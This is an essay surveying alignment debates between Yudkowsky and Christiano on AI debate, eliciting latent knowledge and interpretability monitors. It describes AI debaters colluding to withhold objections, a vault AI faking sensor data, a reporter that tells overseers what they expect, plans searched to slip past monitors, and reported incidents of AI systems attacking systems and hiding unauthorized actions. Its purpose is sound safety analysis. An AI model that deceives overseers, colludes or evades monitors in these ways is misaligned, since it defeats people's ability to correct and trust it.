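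The charge is fair if item 35 is meant as a reply to debate, because the item describes two finished agents with fixed aims and doesn't consider how training them to expose each other would have changed those aims. But Christiano admits that he may be misreading it, and it makes better sense as a warning about superintelligences that already exist. The two also disagree less about timing than they appear to. Yudkowsky says that human-level AIs could not verify each other's commitments, and Christiano says in point 23 that early AI systems will be too messy to understand each other by reading code. Both therefore expect bargains between AIs to come late, and the question is how much useful work people can get out of AI systems before then.

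Christiano's answer has a gap, because training can reinforce only the objections that a debater raises. If both debaters always withhold their objections, the judge never has a chance to reward one for objecting. Developers may well train a model by having it debate a copy of itself, and the two copies might coordinate without reading any code, because each expects the other to act as it does. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms.

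Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now list this as an unsolved problem. Their paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before they could argue from debate that a system is safe. Besides debate, the argument requires good human input, a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments (described below), and "exploration guarantees", meaning assurance that the AI tries its best moves during training. Even then, it covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a catastrophe, and so doesn't cover Yudkowsky's pivotal act.

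### Whether people can judge

Yudkowsky discusses debate by name in *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026), an essay he mostly drafted in 2021. The title refers to the fable of the mice who plan to hang a bell on the cat, which none of them can do. He thinks many alignment proposals are similar, with much detail around one impossible step. In the essay, he separates the two claims that Christiano had accused him of mixing. The first is that the AIs might sacrifice themselves for each other. The second is that people can misjudge competing arguments, just as they misjudge single statements, which he says would make debate fail even if the AIs competed as hard as Christiano hopes.

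Yudkowsky had pressed Irving on AI debate in August 2026, in a public debate at an alignment theory conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, and Irving indicated strong disagreement. Yudkowsky later asked about judges who all accept the same bad steps. Debate clearly fails if the judges are flipping coins, so he asked what property judges need that coins lack, other than being free of bias. Irving reportedly said it was a good question and that he might have to get back to him.

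Adding judges to a debate can make the verdict less reliable if they share a misconception. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right about a step, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A dishonest debater can also choose where to put an error. If people misjudge only one step in ten thousand, an argument of a million steps has about a hundred where they would miss it.

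One commenter on *Cat-Belling Problems* answered that the judgments only have to correlate with the truth, which coin flips don't. Correlation is necessary but far too weak, since judges who are right 90% of the time can still be reliably wrong about the steps a liar picks. Another commenter gave the better answer that an honest debater can rephrase the argument or attack the misconception first. Irving and his co-authors had considered this in 2018, when they discussed belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions one already believes. They expected good debaters to try to change the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving call systematic human error a weak point of debate and propose changes that would partly protect against it. Yudkowsky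 had found a real weakness, but debate's proponents already knew about it and were working on it.

Yudkowsky cites Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, as proof that a community can hear the right argument and fail to recognise it. Its standard estimate, which followed a 2020 report by its researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for AGI at 2050. Yudkowsky had published an essay against that estimate. Open Philanthropy later ran an essay contest to dispute its views, and he says that every prize went to an essay arguing for longer timelines and lower risks.

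This example is weaker than he makes it. One commenter pointed out that Cotra's draft gave a range from 2025 to 2100, with 2040 as the most likely date, so it did not rule out an early arrival. Another quoted Yudkowsky's essay, in which he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would get about as good as GPT-4 would be, "but not much better", before levelling off. Judges could have had good reasons to doubt an essay whose conclusion was right. The contest also had no AI opponents trained to find the weakest step in an argument and narrow the dispute to it. Still, forecasts about AI and arguments that an alignment plan will work may not contain any small step that settles them.

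A commenter who was also sceptical of debate objected that bad judges would ruin any alignment plan, since people would argue about the plan whoever had written it. Yudkowsky replied that he would not trust even himself as the judge, because an AI smart enough to solve alignment would be smart enough to fool him about whether it had. He makes a similar point in item 36 of "AGI Ruin", where he says that people in the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air came out, and that people manipulated by a superintelligence would understand its methods no better.

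Christiano disputes the order of events in point 25. He argues that a mind with a human profile of abilities would become superhuman at research and persuasion at around the same time, and that several things favour research. Developers train AIs mainly for research and give them tools for it, and many AIs can collaborate on it, while a debater manipulates alone. He also very weakly expects AIs to be relatively better at research, because human evolution did little to prepare people for it. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that manipulation must come first, but the point about training fits debate badly. Debate trains persuasion directly by rewarding a debater for convincing a person, and its safety depends on an equally persuasive opponent who can expose manipulation.

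### Whether checking is easier than producing

In item 30, Yudkowsky claims that people could not check in advance any AGI output that would save the world. He argues that if people could foresee all the effects of a plan, the AI that made it would be much weaker than they are in that domain. Christiano replies in point 19 that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it.

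Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends on what people are checking for. A counterexample to a mathematical conjecture may take years to find and a minute to confirm. Showing that a program has no harmful side effects is much harder, which is Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem. One commenter on *Cat-Belling Problems* cited the programmer Joel Spolsky's remark that code is harder to read than to write, and said he would trust a program he had written himself more than one from an AI coding tool. Debate is meant for this case. The judge doesn't have to search for flaws, because the opponent has a strong incentive to find them, and a flaw is often easy to recognise once someone points it out. A person can therefore reject a plan because of one clear objection without foreseeing all of its effects, a possibility that Yudkowsky's item 30 doesn't address.

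The method still needs an opponent who can find the flaw. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice gives an argument in 10,000 steps, one of which is false, and even she doesn't know which. Bob knows that her conclusion is wrong, but he can't find the error because each step looks 99.99% likely to be right. If the judge rules against Bob, liars can win with any argument that is long and confusing enough. If the judge accepts Bob's word that there must be an error somewhere, honest long arguments lose too. This objection is more precise than any in "AGI Ruin", and it came from the people developing the method.

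In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob gives each step a probability instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to identify a probability that is wrong. In the example, he can put every step at 99.99%, which leaves the whole argument only about a 37% chance of being sound, and Alice can't correct him because she doesn't know where the error is either. But an honest debater with an equally long argument might also lose because of such tiny doubts. The proof therefore assumes that honest debaters can find arguments whose conclusions stay the same when the probabilities change slightly. Nobody knows how many important questions have arguments like that.

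### Experiments on debate and on judging research

The early experiments used people as debaters. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues chose short physics puzzles that confuse most people, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The work led the researchers to the problem of obfuscated arguments.

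Later studies mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment whose organisers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories. Judges did significantly better, and were better at knowing how sure to be, after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single expert argues unopposed for an answer that may be wrong. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, reports that human judges in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues reached 88% accuracy when language models debated, against a baseline of 60%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate also beat consultancy when weak language models judged stronger ones. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that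 the judge couldn't, and results on other tasks were mixed.

These results support the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, but they come from a setting that favours debate. Irving and his co-authors had suggested giving debaters extra information as a stand-in for greater intelligence, since no AI at the time was generally smarter than its judges. But a quoted passage helps a judge who can't see the story much more than it helps one who can't follow the reasoning. Giving the judge more access doesn't always help, either. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports that a judge who can check only some things may do worse. In its experiments, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented histories for three rounds, before a judge that was either the same model or a much smaller one.

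For alignment, the most relevant question is whether anyone can judge safety research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, 60% is not far from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and one scored below it. The test included no debate, so it does not show how well judges would do with an opposing debater's help. But if people disagree with the experts on nearly a quarter of the pairs, point 19 looks too optimistic about research proposals.

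Point 19 is much stronger when researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People could check this work by rerunning the tests, without understanding why a method worked. They would need debate for proposals with no such test, including any plan for a system that could learn to pass the tests while hiding what it would do elsewhere.

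## Eliciting latent knowledge

Debate and amplification are meant to help people judge an AI's work. ELK is more direct. The AI may already know what is wrong with its plan, so developers could try to train it to tell them.

### The vault and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond with more sensors and machinery than any person could operate, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the vault carried them out. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

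But the video can look good even if the diamond is gone. Some sequence of actions may put a convincing fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. People who see only the video will rate these plans as highly as plans that work. More cameras would make people harder to fool, but the AI would still search for whatever looks good, and Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than the AI learns to defeat them.

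But the predictor must in some sense know about the fake, because it could not correctly predict what the camera will show after the tampering without taking the tampering into account. And people only need to know whether the diamond is still in the room, not how the theft worked or what the AI is trying to do. If they learn it is gone, they reject the plan and the search goes on.

Developers could therefore add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter would use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers have to train it on questions that people can answer confidently, such as those about videos in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope that if the reporter answers these questions honestly, it will also answer the hard ones honestly.

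This training could produce two different reporters. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions, and reports that. If a perfect fake is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

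On the training questions, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers. Gradient descent adjusts the network using only those answers, so it may produce either reporter. Human labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 videos out of 10,000, the human simulator agrees with all of the labels and the direct translator agrees with 99.8% of them.

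In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone talking to a system that has learned to say whatever its questioner is most likely to believe. The questioner asks for an important superintelligent insight. The system answers that his outgroup (roughly, the people he already dislikes) causes all problems, and he is delighted with the answer.

### Building a strategy and breaking it

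ARC treats the problem as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either show that the situation is implausible or propose another method. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely, but the failure has to be clear-cut, meaning that the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

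In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. The observers think of three others, find no sign of them, and conclude that nobody touched the camera. The operator's label is correct, so training now penalises a reporter that simulates the observers. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter passes every training question, but it fails when the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

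The builder then tries to improve what people know, with AI assistants trained by debate or amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, so that the assistants do science and honestly describe the results as well as they can. The breaker still wins, because the assistants have to produce knowledge that people can follow, which might take far more computing power than the gradient descent that gave the predictor its knowledge. A stronger version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might take much less computation to train than a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training, so this counts as a defeat for the builder.

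Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and by 2021 he thought the most severe were those that remain even when both methods work. ELK was ARC's attempt to deal with these obstacles, so it is misleading to list debate, ELK and amplification as three parallel hopes. A critic who said in 2022 that debate and amplification were not enough in the worst case would have been agreeing with Christiano.

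In a third strategy, called imitative generalization, developers search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best. The breaker answers that the best picture may not contain anything like a diamond or a robber. People would then have an excellent model of the vault without knowing which part of it meant the diamond was safe. ARC calls the task of matching the AI's concepts to human ones "ontology identification", and compares it to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. People might need only a few years to work out which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, because the right match could be obvious once found, but ARC wants a procedure that would find it for any such model.

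They conclude that better training data is not enough, and that something else in the training must favour the direct translator. Penalising reporters that use too much computation might not do this, even though simulating a person seems to take a lot of it. In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that when the AI's model of the world is complex and alien enough, learning what a person would say is faster and simpler than learning to translate. Suppose simulating a person takes a million steps and translating takes one step for each variable in the predictor's model. Translating then takes far fewer steps than simulating a person if the model has a thousand variables, but far more if it has a billion.

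ARC rejects a method if it fails in even one unlikely story, because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with too little warning for anyone to develop another. Simplified worst cases also let researchers test many ideas quickly without waiting for experiments. But they may also lead researchers to throw out methods that would have worked on every system anyone built. Yudkowsky has little reason to object to this worst-case standard, which is close to his own demand that a method survive the first critical try.

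### Ten difficulties and Yudkowsky's list

In point 27 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano answers Yudkowsky's suggestion that nobody else could have written "AGI Ruin". He says ARC's report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. He thinks about half of the difficulties in the report overlap with Yudkowsky's and the others are, if anything, more important. A footnote gives ten examples "off the top of my head".

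The clearest overlap is with items 18 and 19, where Yudkowsky argues that a reward signal is not reliable evidence of good behaviour because an AI can also earn the reward by deceiving or replacing the people who send it. He adds that nobody knows a function of a webcam's input that guarantees the safety of people outside its view. Christiano's footnote likewise begins with goals defined by sensor data, which an AI can satisfy by compromising the sensors, and the vault example illustrates nearly the same problem as Yudkowsky's webcam.

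Christiano also lists the problem in Yudkowsky's item 20, that a system trained on human ratings learns the raters' errors, and he adds a harder version that item 20 does not cover. Even if people make no mistakes during training, an AI that understands the world already contains a model of people, which training can easily repurpose to predict their judgments. The reporter will then repeat the mistakes people would make on later questions, so paying raters to be more careful would not be enough.

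"AGI Ruin" omits several other difficulties. One is that automated science may fall behind gradient descent even when the AI systems are trying to help. Another is that known training methods seem limited to questions that people could answer with much more computing power. Some bad actions may also have no recognisable consequences for many years, by which time the world may be too complicated for people to judge.

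The last example in the footnote shows how a penalty on slow answers can backfire. The system may learn to search for a procedure and then run it. If the search takes most of the time, the penalty favours whichever procedure is quickest to find, even if it is slow to run. So even if answering honestly is faster, developers can't count on the penalty to favour it.

Christiano's estimate that half of the ten overlap is about right if near matches count. It is harder to say whether the rest are more important. Most of them arise when someone accepts the problems in items 18 to 20 and tries to get around them, so they matter a lot to anyone training a reporter and much less to someone who thinks the whole approach will take too long. But they are good evidence for Christiano's narrower claim that other people were already doing careful work on what goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues wrote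 that many researchers had described problems similar to the basic one over the previous ten years, and that their own contribution was to discuss it more precisely.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new ideas, called the problem unsolved in the worst case because ARC could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of. The researchers had been optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either solving the problem or understanding clearly why it is hard. The long record of failed strategies that Christiano cited is a good answer to the claim that nobody else looks for failures. It is weaker evidence of a serious hope, since the hope lay mostly in strategies ARC had yet to find.

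### What MIRI researchers said before the report

Yudkowsky had been fairly hopeful about a closely related problem. In March 2021, nine months before the report, he commented on a draft by Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote the report. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on models that already contained more knowledge in some area than the people training them had. She asked, for example, how to get GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to give "the best health advice it can give" when it might contain more knowledge about illness than its raters had.

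Yudkowsky liked the question because it exposed a larger problem. GPT-3 plainly contained a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. Yudkowsky agreed with Cotra's summary of his attitude as "cautious relative optimism" compared with his view of other alignment work outside MIRI. He said MIRI might directly fund a proposal in this area if it looked as good as an earlier project on training models to summarise text and Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, was slow to fund it.

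Yudkowsky's doubts were about the method. He had more hope for researchers who tried to find the medical knowledge inside the network than for those who retrained it from outside with human feedback. He also expected 19 in 20 clever ideas in machine learning to disappoint, so he wanted Cotra to state the problem precisely and leave the solution open. ARC's report later partly supported his first point. Its reporter reads the predictor's internal calculations, but people still train the reporter by labelling its answers, and the builder's proposals repeatedly fail, which suggests that labels alone cannot make it honest.

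Yudkowsky also warned against trusting a method just because it had worked on weaker models. Researchers might have tested it on an AI that could not yet model human psychology in detail, or with only a little optimisation, or in an environment the AI was not changing. He wanted them to list such conditions, because any of them could stop holding with a more capable system. When Cotra described conceptual researchers as assuming that networks will generalise in the worst possible way, he replied that this was humanity's experience of machine learning so far.

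Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, pointed out that Christiano had already written about getting models to tell people everything they know, under the name "ascription universality". He wanted people to work on that directly. Cotra answered that Christiano was probably attempting the impossible, because he assumed a system was unsafe unless he had an argument in advance that it was safe. She added that something less strict might work perfectly well. Hubinger agreed and called this one of his biggest disagreements with Christiano, although he thought finding out how far the idea could go would be very useful.

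So two MIRI researchers had thought seriously about the problem, and one doubted Christiano's approach for a reason that Christiano's future co-author shared. But they commented too early to have seen ARC's strategies or counterexamples, so the exchange isn't evidence that anyone at MIRI engaged with the report itself.

In item 27 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky says that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. This applies to the vault, whose AI would search for plans that the reporter approves, and so would tend to find any plan the reporter is wrong about. This is a good argument for ARC's insistence on the worst case. In item 26, he says that knowing a system is planning to kill people doesn't enable them to build a stronger system that isn't. ELK is meant to do more than warn people, since they would use the reporter's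 answers to choose among plans. But it would not stop a rival developer who had no reporter, which was also part of Yudkowsky's point.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Recent interpretability work is closer to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2021 than to ARC's trained reporter. He said then that every year or two he checked whether Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had all the money he could use, and that he wished someone could spend a billion dollars on such research. According to EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what a model knows is some variation on asking it.

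Asking a model what it knows and reading the reasoning it writes before answering are both becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what a model was thinking, which it may never have put into words.

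Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is text, so training can reward the text for preserving information about the activity, without a person having to judge whether the text is true. That removes the most obvious reason for a human simulator to appear. It does not guarantee honesty, because a description could preserve the information and still mislead someone who takes the words in their ordinary sense.

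Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one set changes when the numbers in another set change slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text, but some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar internal activity, calculate a separate table for each group, and learn how much weight to give each table, which mostly means discarding the groups that give poor results. On their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they caution that the result is preliminary.

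These tools count against part of item 33 of "AGI Ruin", where Yudkowsky wrote that the contents of GPT-3 were very likely too alien to translate well into comprehensible human thinking. Researchers now get useful words out of far more capable models. But a lens that returns words can't show a concept that has no word, and ARC's breaker relies on such a concept. The words also don't show what the model believes. If the lens returned "fake" and "diamond" for the vault, the predictor might have concluded that the diamond was a fake, or only considered the possibility.

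Any such tool is also hard to check, because researchers can confirm that a read-out is right only when they have some other way to find out what the model knows. Success in those cases is encouraging, but they resemble the easy questions on which ARC trained its imaginary reporter, and the human simulator would have answered those correctly too.

Lindsey writes that turning internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

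An imperfect monitor can still be very useful against misbehaviour that nobody has optimised to escape it. A monitor that misses one bad plan in a thousand will stop nearly all of those that arise by accident. But if the vault's AI searched through 50,000 plans that fool the camera, about fifty would also get past the monitor, and the AI would need only one.
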